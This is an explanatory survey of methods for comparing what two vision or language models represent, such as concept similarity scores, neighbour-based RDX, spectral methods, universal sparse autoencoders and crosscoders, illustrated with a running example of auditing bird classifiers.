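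This is good evidence that the method can isolate a single difference without disturbing the other scores. The case was fairly easy, though, because half the second network's training photographs had pink squares on them and it had learned to discard them. An ordinary classifier trained without the squares might well represent pink, because colour is useful for recognising birds. Its activations could then predict the pink-square concept even though its eider predictions didn't depend on pink.

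### Four pairs of real models

Kondapaneni and colleagues then compared four pairs of ready-made networks at the last layer before the output:

| Pair | Main difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | Size | 70.6% and 79.8% on ImageNet |
| ViT-S and ViT-L | Size | 81.3% and 85.8% on ImageNet |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-S | Architecture | 79.8% and 81.3% on ImageNet |
| DINO and MAE | Method of pretraining without labels | Both 71.2% on bird photographs |

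Each concept received a similarity score and an importance score. The importance score, computed with integrated gradients, measured how much the concept mattered to the predictions of the network it came from. Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. Many of the dissimilar ones, especially in ResNets, hardly mattered to the predictions. But in every pair of models except DINO and MAE, several concepts of medium or high importance had low or medium similarity.

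The researchers conclude that most of the difference between two models comes from concepts of medium similarity and medium importance, whose effects add up, although some important concepts are present in only one model. If the same is true of the group's classifiers, searching for one missing concept could overlook most of the difference between them.

A similarity score is also hard to judge without knowing how similar two networks trained in the same way would be. DINO and MAE had an average similarity of 0.80. When the researchers fine-tuned DINO twice on the bird photographs with different random seeds, the two versions scored 0.89. More than half of the gap between 0.80 and a perfect score of 1 therefore appears even when the pretraining is identical.

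In another experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on the bird photographs without any of the 169 waterbird classes, then froze the encoder and trained only the head on all the classes. Accuracy was 25%, compared with 34% for a network trained on everything. Yet the number of dissimilar concepts was only slightly higher than for two networks that differed only in their random seed, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps features learned from other birds describe waterbirds reasonably well. But the comparison barely registered a change that lowered accuracy by nine points, so high similarity scores don't prove that the group's classifiers are equally good.

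Adding photographs of cars to the training data had a much larger effect. It made each network worse at predicting the other's concepts, even though only one network's encoder was trained on cars. One of that network's new concepts was a racing stripe associated with the Shelby Mustang. The other network's car concepts seemed to depend mainly on colour.

### Replacing one concept at a time

A low score may come from errors on patches where the concept makes no difference to the prediction. To check whether the errors matter, Kondapaneni and colleagues use a replacement test. They take the first network's coefficients, replace those of one concept with the values predicted from the second network, rebuild the activations, and run the first network's head. Then they repeat this with the values predicted from the first network's own activations, and compare the results in three ways:

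- the distance between the two sets of rebuilt activations
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs, which measures how far the two sets of class probabilities differ
- the share of patches that get the same predicted class

No regression is perfect, so comparing with the network's own predictions lets the test count only the extra error from using the other network.

The shaded bill from the four patches has a real coefficient of 4, but suppose the first classifier's activations predict 3.8 and the second classifier's predict 0. If the head adds 0.5 to the coot logit per unit of white bill, switching from the first prediction to the second lowers the logit by 1.9, which could easily change the answer. If the head adds only 0.01 per unit, the logit falls by 0.038, which is unlikely to change it.

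As similarity fell, the distance between the activations grew. The class probabilities also changed more if the concept was important enough, but did not change if it was unimportant. Whether the predicted class changed depended on both similarity and importance. These trends roughly held for all four pairs. For DINO and MAE, smaller drops in similarity had about the same effect as larger drops in the other pairs, so the same drop can be harmless in one comparison and serious in another.

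The test connects the scores to behaviour, which a similarity score alone cannot do. However, it runs only the first network's head, so it can show that this head depends on information the regression failed to recover from the second network, but not how the second network makes its own predictions.

### From collages to descriptions

The clearest real example of a low score that matters is ResNet-50's barbell concept. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggested from it that ViT-S has no feature for hands lifting weights. But many of the concept's top patches also show the uprights of a squat rack, and the regression from ViT-S underestimates the concept on patches with racks as well as those with people. The missing feature could therefore also involve the racks.

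In another example, ViT-S had a concept for strawberries mixed with other fruit. ResNet-50 could not reproduce it, and the regression predicted values that were too high for pictures that contained only strawberries. The researchers point out that such differences don't necessarily make a model worse, because there are many good ways to recognise a strawberry.

For one volleyball concept, the prediction was traced back to individual neurons. ResNet-50 had a concept for players in action, often with their hands near or above the net. The regression from ResNet-18 overestimated this concept in images of close-ups of nets and balls high in the air. One of the neurons most important to the regression responded to the edges of nets, other grid-like textures and balls in the air. This supports the idea that the regression approximated the concept by combining loosely related features, and it is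 better evidence than the collages alone.

People's descriptions of collages are subjective, so the researchers also gave ChatGPT-4o pairs of collages, one showing the concept's top patches and the other showing the overestimated patches. They asked for a sentence about each collage, a similarity, a difference, and a yes-or-no judgement on whether the collages differed in meaning. For the barbell concept, the output described people lifting weights in one collage and mostly equipment, with fewer people, in the other, which matched the researchers' own reading.

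The judgement was "yes" for all six reported concepts, but those concepts were selected because the networks differed on them. A useful control would be to submit two collages of the same concept and count how often the answer is still "yes". Without this control, the descriptions are little more than a convenient second opinion.

### When the prediction fails

A low similarity score can result from the dictionary rather than a difference between the models, because the dictionary's reconstruction error varies between networks. At the last layer, the error was 206 for ResNet-50, 927 for ViT-S and 1,651 for ViT-L. These raw figures may partly reflect the scale of each network's activations, but Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that differences in reconstruction could explain some of their similarity results.

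The results also depend on the settings. Raising the number of concepts from 10 to 20 reduced the reconstruction error but disproportionately increased the number of dissimilar concepts. A stronger penalty in the regression lowered the scores. A statement such as "the first classifier has three concepts that the second lacks" therefore means little without the settings that produced it. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers, notes that concepts found separately in each model partly overlap, which makes the differences harder to interpret.

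Even with a perfect dictionary, a failed linear prediction would not prove that the concept is absent from the second classifier. Suppose the first classifier has a concept for a lone bird, while the second has one activation for a bird on the left and another for a bird on the right. For four pictures showing no bird, a bird on the left, a bird on the right, and birds on both sides, the lone-bird coefficients are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The best linear prediction from the second classifier's two activations is 0.5 for every picture, even though those activations determine the coefficient exactly.

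If these activations feed a linear head, the head can't extract the lone-bird concept either, so the failure is still evidence about what the classifier can do. At an earlier layer, it is much weaker evidence because later layers could compute the concept.

Networks can also learn a feature well but represent it weakly, so that it explains little of the variance in their activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to classify two features of its input, one simple and one highly nonlinear. The network classified both correctly on new data, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the nonlinear one only about 5%. RSVC's regression could miss such a weakly represented feature, because its penalty discourages the large or numerous weights needed to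 recover it.

Lampinen and colleagues add that two networks can compute the same nonlinear feature in incompatible ways, each discarding information the other keeps. In one comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks looked more similar to networks trained on easy tasks than to others trained on the same hard tasks. If the second classifier fails to predict a coot concept, it may have solved the same problem through different intermediate steps.

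### When the prediction succeeds

A high score means that some combination of the second network's activations tracks the concept, but the second network's own dictionary may still lack a matching concept. Dhimoila and colleagues tested this distinction by training sparse autoencoders on pairs of vision models. When they trained the autoencoders to translate one model's activations into the other's, translation scored 0.73, but agreement between individual concepts scored only 0.22. Training for agreement instead raised agreement to 0.60 but left translation at 0.14, about the same as with no alignment training.

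A high score also doesn't mean that the two models behave alike. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that networks with two linear layers can produce the same outputs from very different inner activations. In one example, they arranged the activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs. The same activations can also support different outputs. Both kinds of mismatch are much more limited in networks that have to tolerate noise in their weights, so activations and outputs may be more closely linked in trained classifiers than the theory requires. Still, if the second classifier's activations predict both the white bill and the open water almost perfectly, the group will have to audit the classifier's head to find out which of them it uses to recognise coots.

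## How can a comparison be aimed at what two models disagree about?

When two models are similar, the concepts found separately in each can look the same, which hides how the models differ. Kondapaneni and colleagues raise this problem in *Representational Difference Explanations*, a follow-up to their paper on RSVC. Their new method, RDX, uses both models from the start by searching for images that are close together in one model's activations but far apart in the other's.

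### Handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s

Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. They saved one copy early in training, at 94% accuracy, and another at the end, at 98%. Then they factorised each copy's activations into three concepts and displayed the images with the highest coefficients. The two displays were nearly identical. Their project page includes a difficult game in which visitors try to match each set of images to the right copy.

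Both copies have a concept that is strongest for 5s. Its coefficients for 3s and 8s are also fairly high in the early copy but lower in the final copy. This difference helps explain why the early copy makes more mistakes, but it isn't visible in the concept's top images, which are all clear 5s.

K-means, which sorts images into groups around central points, has the same problem, because the images nearest the centre of a group are easy for both copies. The sparse autoencoder did worse, because its images for the early copy looked better sorted than those for the final copy, and a viewer could have taken the weaker copy for the stronger one. But each autoencoder had only three concepts, far fewer than is usual, so this result is weak evidence about autoencoders in general.

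Studying single images doesn't solve the problem either. The factorisation represented one normal 5 as a weighted sum of two concepts, one illustrated by strange 5s and 8s and the other by normal 8s. Few people could work out from those pictures that the sum represents a normal 5.

Kondapaneni and colleagues did not test RSVC. Its extra collages of badly predicted patches might have shown more about the digits than the methods they tested did.

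### From neighbours to image grids

RDX does without concept vectors and compares which images are neighbours in each model. To find what model $A$ groups together and model $B$ does not, it works like this:

1. Run the same images through both models and measure the distance between every pair of images in each model's activations.
2. Replace the distances with ranks. Seen from image $i$, the nearest other image has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. This makes the two models comparable even if one has much larger activations.
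3. Compute a difference for each pair of images from its ranks in the two models.
4. Turn the differences into affinities, which are large for pairs that are much closer in $A$ than in $B$. Average the two affinities for each pair, because image $i$ may rank $j$ differently from how $j$ ranks $i$.
5. Apply spectral clustering, which divides the images into groups of reasonable size while cutting as little affinity as possible. Make one group more than needed and discard the one with the lowest average affinity, which mostly contains images that both models arrange in the same way.
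6. In each remaining group, find the image with the highest total affinity to its closest partners, and show them all in a three-by-three grid.

Swapping the models then gives the images that only $B$ groups together. The difference in step 3 is

$$G_{ij} = \tanh\!\left(\gamma \, \frac{D^A_{ij} - D^B_{ij}}{\min(D^A_{ij},\, D^B_{ij})}\right)$$

where $D^A_{ij}$ and $D^B_{ij}$ are the ranks of image $j$ seen from image $i$. The function $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and 1, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly it approaches those limits. The affinity is $F_{ij} = e^{-\beta G_{ij}}$. The researchers set $\beta$ to 5 and $\gamma$ to 0.05 or 0.1.

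They explain the division with two pairs of images. One has rank 500 in $A$ and 600 in $B$, and the other has rank 1 in $A$ and 101 in $B$. Subtraction gives −100 for both. But the first pair is dissimilar in both models, while the second is a closest match in $A$ and nothing special in $B$. Here are the results for these and some other pairs, with $\gamma = 0.1$:

| Rank in A | Rank in B | Difference | Affinity |
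|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 600 | −0.02 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 101 | −1.00 | 148 |
| 1 | 11 | −0.76 | 45 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.007 |

The third row shows a possible weakness. The eleventh-nearest of 1,500 images is still very near, yet the pair gets an affinity of 45. RDX could therefore be sensitive to small changes in neighbor ranking within a group that both models share. The clustering probably removes some of these, because a cluster needs many strong links at once.

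On the digits, RDX found images that only the early copy grouped together, including oddly written 3s, 5s and 8s mixed in the same grids. It also found difficult 3s and 5s that only the final copy grouped correctly, but no 8s. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each copy's activations. The two classifiers agreed on 95% of the 3s, 95% of the 5s and 98% of the 8s. These results are useful support for RDX's findings because RDX had no access to the classifiers.

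Suppose the conservation group compares a classifier that arranges photographs by water with one that arranges them by bills. RDX might show a grid of coots and moorhens on lakes for the first, and a grid of coots on lakes and lawns for the second. The group wouldn't need to think of water beforehand. But it would get pictures instead of a concept vector, and would have to train a vector on those pictures before it could erase the concept or calculate the concept's share of the coot logit. Grids are also a poor way to show properties that vary by degree. Kondapaneni and colleagues give the example of "roundness", which RDX would have to split into several groups of shapes.

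The two sets of activations can also come from different layers of one network. *How BiomedCLIP Builds Its Understanding of Chest X-Rays, Layer by Layer* presents preliminary results from applying RDX this way to 2,500 X-rays.

### Aligning the models first

Two models can contain the same information but give it different weight. Suppose each of the group's classifiers has one activation for a white bill and one for open water:

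| Photograph | First classifier (bill, water) | Second classifier (bill, water) |
|---|---|---|
| Coot on a lake | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Coot on a lawn | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Moorhen on a lake | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |

In the first classifier, the coot on the lake is closer to the moorhen than to the other coot. In the second, it is closer to the other coot. RDX would treat this as a disagreement, although tripling the first classifier's bill activation and dividing its water activation by three would make the two classifiers' activations identical.

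To remove such differences, the researchers can align the models before running RDX. They look for a matrix $M$ that makes one model's activations as similar as possible to the other's, measured by CKA:

$$\min_M \; 1 - \mathrm{CKA}(AM, B)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the tables of activations with one row per image. The researchers fit $M$ on 70% of the images and use the rest to choose the best version.

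In a comparison of CLIP with a fine-tuned version of it on photographs of maple trees, one of the groups that RDX found contained trees in autumn colours. After alignment, this group no longer appeared. Both models could represent autumn foliage, but the fine-tuned one gave it less weight.

Alignment makes sense for comparing how useful two encoders' activations are to a linear head, because the head's weights can rescale them. The unaligned comparison is more relevant if people use the activations directly, for example to search for similar photographs. Kondapaneni and colleagues warn that two different alignments could fit equally well and lead to different, equally valid explanations. Since CKA is an imperfect measure, another linear map might also remove a difference that remains after alignment.

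### Planted differences

The researchers next tested RDX on differences they had created themselves. In one test, they trained two networks on ordinary digits and digits flipped upside down. They labeled a flipped 6 as a 6 for the first network but gave it a new label for the second. The first network should therefore mix flipped and ordinary digits, and the second should separate them.

RDX showed the difference between the two networks clearly. Its grids for the first network mixed flipped and ordinary 6s, 7s and 9s, while those for the second contained separate groups of 3s, flipped 5s and flipped 2s. The grids from K-means and matrix factorisation looked almost random. In other tests, the researchers flipped the digits sideways or trained networks to confuse two digits, such as 4s and 9s. At best, two of the six grids from an older method concerned the planted difference.

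In a harder test, the researchers used a model that identifies bird species by first scoring each photograph on 112 attributes chosen by people, such as "spotted wing". They treated these scores as the model's activations, deleted the one for spotted wings, and compared the remaining scores with the full set on about 5,000 photographs.

The grids for the reduced set mixed birds with and without spotted wings, while the grids for the full set contained mostly spotted wings. A version of matrix factorisation that allows negative activations produced almost the same grids for both sets, showing groups unrelated to the deletion, such as yellow birds and seabirds.

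RDX's ability to find one missing number out of 112 is impressive, but two real networks rarely differ so neatly, and the researchers knew what to look for in the grids. Their test with a deleted "yellow back" score shows how much that knowledge can matter. The reduced set mixed birds that had coloured backs and black faces with birds that had coloured faces and black backs. At first glance, though, it seemed to group red and yellow birds better than the full set did, and someone who didn't know about the deletion might easily have missed the mixing.

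### A score that suits the method

The researchers compare RDX with the older methods using a measure they call the binary success rate. For a grid meant to show what only $A$ groups together, this is the share of image pairs whose rank is smaller in $A$ than in $B$. RDX scored higher than the older methods in all the main experiments.

This is a weak result because the score measures the same property that RDX uses to select images. A pair counts as a success whenever $G_{ij}$ is negative, and RDX builds its grids from pairs with strongly negative values. The older methods select images using one model at a time, so they can't optimize for this score. The result confirms that the clustering works as intended, but it can't show that the grids help anyone understand the models. The researchers also chose $\gamma$ by its effect on this score, using one comparison from each group of experiments.

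Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, warning that two methods can have the same score but produce grids with a very different focus. They advise against optimising the score directly. In their example, one network had learned to confuse 3s and 5s and the other had not. With ranks, all three grids for the second network showed clean groups of 3s. With rescaled distances, only one grid did, and the other two were unrelated to the planted difference. The printed scores for this example contradict the paper's text, so they don't help to judge how well the score tracks relevance.

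A fairer test would be to show people the grids without saying what had changed and ask them to identify the difference. The planted differences would suit this test because the right answer is known.

### Primates, maples and crows

The researchers then compared ready-made models on small groups of easily confused classes. For DINO and its successor DINOv2, they used four groups of three ImageNet classes, including gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys. For CLIP and a version fine-tuned on wildlife photographs from the website iNaturalist, they used three groups of two to four species. Each class had 500 images.

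For the primates, the grids specific to DINOv2 mostly grouped images by kind of animal. One showed tan gibbons, another showed white-cheeked gibbons, and a third showed siamangs in many places. The grids specific to DINO showed siamangs on grass, distant animals among branches, animals behind fences, and blurry pictures taken from videos or through glass. The researchers suggest that DINO depends more on the background or activity than on the species.

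The maple results were similar. In four of the five grids specific to the fine-tuned CLIP, all nine photographs showed the same species, and in the fifth, seven did. Three of the five grids specific to the original CLIP contained all four species. This is expected, since the fine-tuning used species labels. The fine-tuned model's file name indicates that it had also been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so some of the differences may not come from the wildlife photographs.

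These descriptions sound as if DINOv2 and the fine-tuned CLIP should be clearly better at telling the classes apart. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations to check:

| Images | Older or original model | Newer or fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mittens, socks and Christmas stockings | DINO: 93.3% | DINOv2: 96.5% |
| Primates | DINO: 91.8% | DINOv2: 92.1% |
| Maples | CLIP: 75.2% | Fine-tuned CLIP: 79.6% |
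| Crows and ravens | CLIP: 79.0% | Fine-tuned CLIP: 78.7% |

For the primates, the accuracies differ by only 0.3 percentage points, although the grids show a clear difference between the models. These figures offer little support for the project page's suggestion that DINOv2's better organisation of primates probably helps it with fine distinctions between classes. For crows and ravens, RDX found a group of footprints specific to the original CLIP, and separate groups of crows in towns and ravens in the wild for the fine-tuned CLIP, but the accuracies were almost the same.

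Where the accuracies differed, only some of the grids could help explain why. In a grid of young maples near rocks and water, the fine-tuned model's classifier got eight of nine photographs right, and the original CLIP's got four. In a grid of sugar maples, they got seven and five right, a gap that could easily be chance. Both classifiers did reasonably well on the fine-tuned model's grids of red maples and silver maples, so the differences those grids show may not matter for telling the species apart.

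In larger experiments, too, disagreement is only weakly linked to mistakes. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) took each image's 50 nearest neighbours in CLIP and measured disagreement by how many were missing from its 50 nearest in two other vision models. They compared this with the error of a linear classifier that used CLIP's activations. The average rank correlation across nine datasets was 0.18. Ignoring ties, this means that if we pick two images at random, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 59% of the time.

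Ma and colleagues trained a small network to predict the disagreement from CLIP's activations alone, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the measured values. This suggests the disagreement isn't random, and it supports the idea behind RDX that models disagree in patterns worth examining.

### Comparing larger sets of images

RDX stores a number for every pair of images, so doubling the images quadruples the memory. Kondapaneni and colleagues used at most about 5,000 images, or 25 million pairs, which took 33 seconds. With 100,000 images, RDX would have to store 10 billion pairs. The memory use hardly matters for a few bird species, but it rules out running RDX directly on all of ImageNet.

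Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, avoid the problem with a related method called SPEC. They start from a table of similarities between images for each model, $K_A$ and $K_B$, and subtract one from the other:

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{n}(K_A - K_B)$$

If both models group the same images equally strongly, the entries for those images cancel. Large positive entries remain where the images are similar only under $A$. SPEC then computes the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$, each of which assigns a weight to every image. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues identify the groups on which the models differ most. SPEC can recover the same eigenvectors from a much smaller table, whose size depends on the number of features instead of the number of images, so computing time grows only linearly with the number of images.

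Jalali and colleagues wrote misleading labels across photographs from ten ImageNet classes. CLIP grouped the photographs by the written words, while DINOv2 grouped them by what the photographs showed. On a set of dog breeds, DINOv2 grouped the pictures mainly by breed and CLIP by the dogs' poses. They also retrained CLIP with a penalty for differing from DINOv2. A linear classifier on CLIP's activations then reached 73.9% accuracy on ImageNet, up from 67.2%, compared with 79.0% for DINOv2.

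When we subtract the tables, the largest differences may come from groups that both models have. *KODA* (Wu, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) sets out to fix this weakness. Suppose eleven photographs of coots on lakes have a similarity of 1 to one another in $A$ and 0.6 in $B$, while four photographs of coots on lawns have a similarity of 1 in $A$ and 0 in $B$. Leaving out the division by $n$, the eigenvalue is $10 \times 0.4 = 4$ for the lake group and $3 \times 1 = 3$ for the lawn group. SPEC would list the lake coots first, although both models group them and only $A$ groups the coots on lawns.

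Wu and colleagues therefore set a limit on how strongly $B$ may group the images:

$$\max_x \; x^\top K_A x \quad \text{subject to} \quad x^\top K_B x \le \epsilon, \quad \lVert x \rVert = 1$$

The list $x$ contains a weight for each image. With equal weights within a group, $x^\top K_B x$ is 7 for the lake coots and 1 for the lawn coots. If $\epsilon$ is 1, the search rejects the lake group and returns the four coots on lawns. If $\epsilon$ were 2, the best solution would already also include some of the lake coots.

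## Can several models share one set of concepts?

RSVC and RDX compare models two at a time. With five classifiers, the conservation group would need ten comparisons, and each would produce new, unnamed concepts to interpret. The group could instead train one concept dictionary for all five. "White bill" would then have the same number in every classifier, so the group would only have to name it once.

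### One list of concepts, several dictionaries

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, extend the sparse autoencoder to several vision models. Each model has its own encoder and its own dictionary, but the numbering of the concepts is common to all of them. Each training step works like this:

1. Pick one model at random and take its activations for a batch of images.
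2. Run them through that model's encoder. For each image patch, keep the few largest coefficients and set the rest to zero.
3. Use these coefficients to rebuild the activations of every model, each with its own dictionary.
4. Add up the errors, and adjust the chosen model's encoder and dictionary to reduce the total.

In symbols, if step 1 picks model $i$,

$$u = \mathrm{TopK}\big((a_i - b_i)E_i\big), \qquad \hat a_j = uW_j, \qquad L = \sum_j \lVert a_j - \hat a_j \rVert$$

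where $E_i$ and $b_i$ belong to the encoder of model $i$, $W_j$ is the dictionary of model $j$, and the sum runs over all the models.

Suppose a patch has a coefficient of 2 for white bill and 1 for open water. The first classifier has two activations, with (1, 0) as its bill vector and (1, 1) as its water vector, so its rebuilt activations are 2 × (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1). The second has three activations, with (0, 2, 1) as its bill vector and (1, 0, 1) as its water vector, so its rebuilt activations are 2 × (0, 2, 1) + (1, 0, 1) = (1, 4, 3). The same two coefficients rebuild the activations of both classifiers, even though the classifiers' vectors differ in their values and number of entries.

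Thasarathan and colleagues trained a shared dictionary of 6,144 concepts on ImageNet for three models: DINOv2, a ViT trained on ImageNet's labels, and SigLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Training took about three days on one graphics card. They counted how often each concept was active in each model and computed a normalised entropy, which is 1 if a concept is active equally often in all three models and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 concepts were at or near 1. Another group clustered around 0.6, which is close to the value for a concept that is active equally often in two models and never in the third ($\log 2 / \log 3 = 0.63$). Few concepts belonged to a single model.

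Equal counts don't prove that a concept is active on the same patches, so the researchers also measured how often it was active in all three models at once. The hundred or so most important concepts were active in all three 50–80% of the time. The average was much lower, at 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the ViT and 34% for SigLIP.

Concepts that were often active in all the models at once also tended to be important, meaning that they contributed a lot to rebuilding the activations (correlation 0.63). This measure of importance doesn't show whether any prediction depends on a concept. Some of the correlation also follows from how the two quantities are defined, since a concept that is often active has both a higher average coefficient and more chances to be active in all the models at once.

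The concepts specific to DINOv2 included converging perspective lines, tilted scenes and the corners of boxes. This fits its training, which rewards consistency between different crops of the same picture.

When the researchers trained an ordinary autoencoder on each model separately, only 23–38% of the universal concepts had a close match among the concepts those autoencoders found. They suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. That may be true, but sparse autoencoders can differ considerably even when retrained on the same model. Without a comparison between two such ordinary autoencoders, it is hard to know how much of the mismatch comes from joint training.

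### Crosscoders

A crosscoder also gives several models one list of concepts, but it computes the coefficients from all the models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, add up the outputs of the encoders before setting negative values to zero:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m a_m E_m + b\Big), \qquad \hat a_m = uW_m + d_m$$

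where $d_m$ is a learned offset. The universal autoencoder can get the coefficients from one model alone, while a crosscoder needs the activations of every model for the same input. There is only one coefficient per concept, so the group can't ask whether "white bill" is more active in the first classifier than in the second. It can compare the lengths of the two concept vectors instead:

$$R = \frac{\lVert w_A \rVert}{\lVert w_A \rVert + \lVert w_B \rVert}$$

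A value near 0.5 means that both models use the concept about equally, and a value near 0 or 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to one of them.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million concepts on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model Anthropic fine-tuned it from. The concepts' ratios fell into three clear groups, one for shared concepts and one for the four to five thousand concepts specific to each model. The researchers could not readily interpret most of the model-specific concepts, which are the ones a comparison is meant to find.

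In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues argue that concepts exclusive to one model tend to merge several unrelated properties because concepts compete for space in the dictionary. Suppose a concept reduces the error by 3 in each model that has it, and the penalty for using it is 1 per model. With two models, a shared concept gives a net reduction of 4, and an exclusive one gives 2. When space is short, an exclusive concept therefore has to explain more to be included. In the models they studied, exclusive concepts were active about ten times as often as shared ones. In simulations, this pattern disappeared when the dictionary had far more space than there were concepts to learn.

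One remedy, from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), is to divide the dictionary into a shared part and a part reserved for each model. A concept in the first model's part can't help reconstruct the second model's activations, so it doesn't compete with shared concepts for space. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, this method recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives. The researchers consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false one.

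Another comparison used two language models of different design, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's part of the dictionary contained a concept for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama's contained one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening or weakening the party concept changed how much Qwen censored its answers on sensitive topics. An ordinary crosscoder found only one version of the party concept, and it was less exclusive to Qwen.

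A concept in a part reserved for one model is exclusive to that model by design, even if the other model has an equivalent. To check for equivalents, Jiralerspong and Bricken used a separately trained linear map to transfer each concept vector to the other model, added it to the activations there, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. The reserved concepts transferred less often than the most one-sided concepts of the ordinary crosscoder. The group would need a check like this before concluding that its second classifier has no white-bill concept.

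### Splitting a similarity score by concept

A shared dictionary can make models look more alike than they are, because joint training rewards agreement. Vielhaben and colleagues instead find each model's concepts separately and measure how well they agree across models. They represent each concept as a non-linear manifold, or curved surface, and describe each activation by how close it lies to each manifold.

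One way to compare two models is with a generalised Rand index. The basic Rand index is the share of pairs of items that two groupings treat the same way, either putting both items together or keeping them apart. For example, one classifier might group a coot on a lake, a coot on a lawn and a moorhen on a lake by species, while another groups them by background. They agree on only one of the three pairs, keeping the coot on the lawn apart from the moorhen on the lake, so the index is 1/3. The generalised version uses degrees of closeness instead of fixed groups.

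Vielhaben and colleagues then divide the result among pairs of concepts, one from each model. The group would get a table showing, for instance, that the first classifier's bill concept has a close counterpart in the second but its water concept does not. The entries give only an upper limit on the total distance between the models, not an exact breakdown.

In a sanity check, the curved concepts worked better for this purpose than linear ones. Vielhaben and colleagues then compared four vision transformers trained with different amounts of supervision. They found some concepts in all four, but models trained with more supervision tended to have less semantically organised activations. This may be because a network trained on labels has only to separate the classes, and placing coots near moorhens and far from trucks does little to help with that. If so, models trained without labels may be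 easier to describe through concepts than the species classifiers the group wants to audit.

### Translating is not the same as matching

Dhimoila and colleagues distinguish two things that a shared dictionary might achieve. Translation means that coefficients from one model, combined with the other model's dictionary, rebuild the other model's activations. Concept consistency means that both encoders give the same coefficients for the same image, so that the concepts match one to one. With $u_A$ and $u_B$ for the two lists of coefficients, the corresponding errors are

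$$\lVert u_A W_B - a_B \rVert^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert u_A - u_B \rVert^2$$

In theory, each property guarantees the other under certain conditions, but their results for pairs of vision models showed that neither reliably leads to the other in practice.

Concepts can translate perfectly between two models even when the models' encoders number them differently. Suppose the first classifier's encoder assigns white bills to concept 5 and the second's assigns them to concept 9, while each dictionary contains a bill vector under both numbers. The first classifier's coefficient for concept 5 then rebuilds the second classifier's activations with zero translation error, but concept 5 is never active when the second classifier processes an image of a white-billed coot. Dhimoila and colleagues explain that a universal autoencoder can get stuck in this state because changing either number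 would temporarily increase the error.

Someone who named concept 5 "white bill" and looked for concept 5 in the second classifier would wrongly conclude that the classifier has no white-bill concept. Some concepts that seem specific to DINOv2 could be such duplicates. Searching the other models for a differently numbered concept with the same top images would help identify them.

Agreement without translation is more surprising, because translation would follow automatically if the coefficients matched exactly and each dictionary rebuilt its own model well. Real coefficients match only approximately, which was evidently not enough for translation to work.

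Dhimoila and colleagues built a benchmark called InterVenchA to measure the two properties separately. One of its tests trains a classifier on a few concept coefficients from one model, then applies it unchanged to the same-numbered concepts in another. If the classifier stays accurate, those concepts carry the same information in both models. Other tests remove the concepts relevant to one task and check whether this harms only that task after the transfer. The translation score uses similar tests on the concept vectors and also measures how well the activations are rebuilt.

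The researchers' own method, the Coupled SAE, simply adds both errors to the usual training objective. Here are its scores for vision models, where higher is better:

| Method | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, coefficients from all models together | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, coefficients from one model alone | 0.319 | 0.000 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.435 |
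| Coupled SAE | 0.732 | 0.795 |

The crosscoder's concepts match well across models only because it computes one set of coefficients for all the models. The match disappears when the input comes from a single model, so a crosscoder is a poor choice if the group wants to name concepts once and later read them in one classifier.

### Eight volunteers and 2,063 choices

High benchmark scores would be of little use if people saw no resemblance between the matched concepts, so Dhimoila and colleagues tested this with eight volunteers. They showed the volunteers the ImageNet pictures that most strongly activated a concept in one model, alongside two sets of pictures from another model. One set was for the concept with the same number, and the other was for a random concept. The volunteers chose whichever set looked more similar to the first model's pictures.

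| Concepts | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| No alignment during training | 51.7% |
| Aligned, but low benchmark score | 58.6% |
| Aligned, with high benchmark score | 66.5% |

After adjusting for differences between people and between concepts, the odds of a correct choice for high-scoring concepts were 1.50 times those for low-scoring concepts and 2.75 times those for concepts from unaligned dictionaries. Both results are clearly distinguishable from no effect, so the benchmark tracks something people can see.

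But guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the volunteers were wrong a third of the time even on the best-scoring concepts. Some of these errors probably come from concepts that are hard to recognise even within one model. Still, a name chosen from one classifier's pictures is only a guess about the other's, so the group should look at pictures from both.

### How much paired data is necessary?

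The scores for the Coupled SAE come from a version trained with matching pairs (two models' activations for the same image) for only 1% of the data. For the rest, training only required the overall distributions of coefficients and activations to agree.

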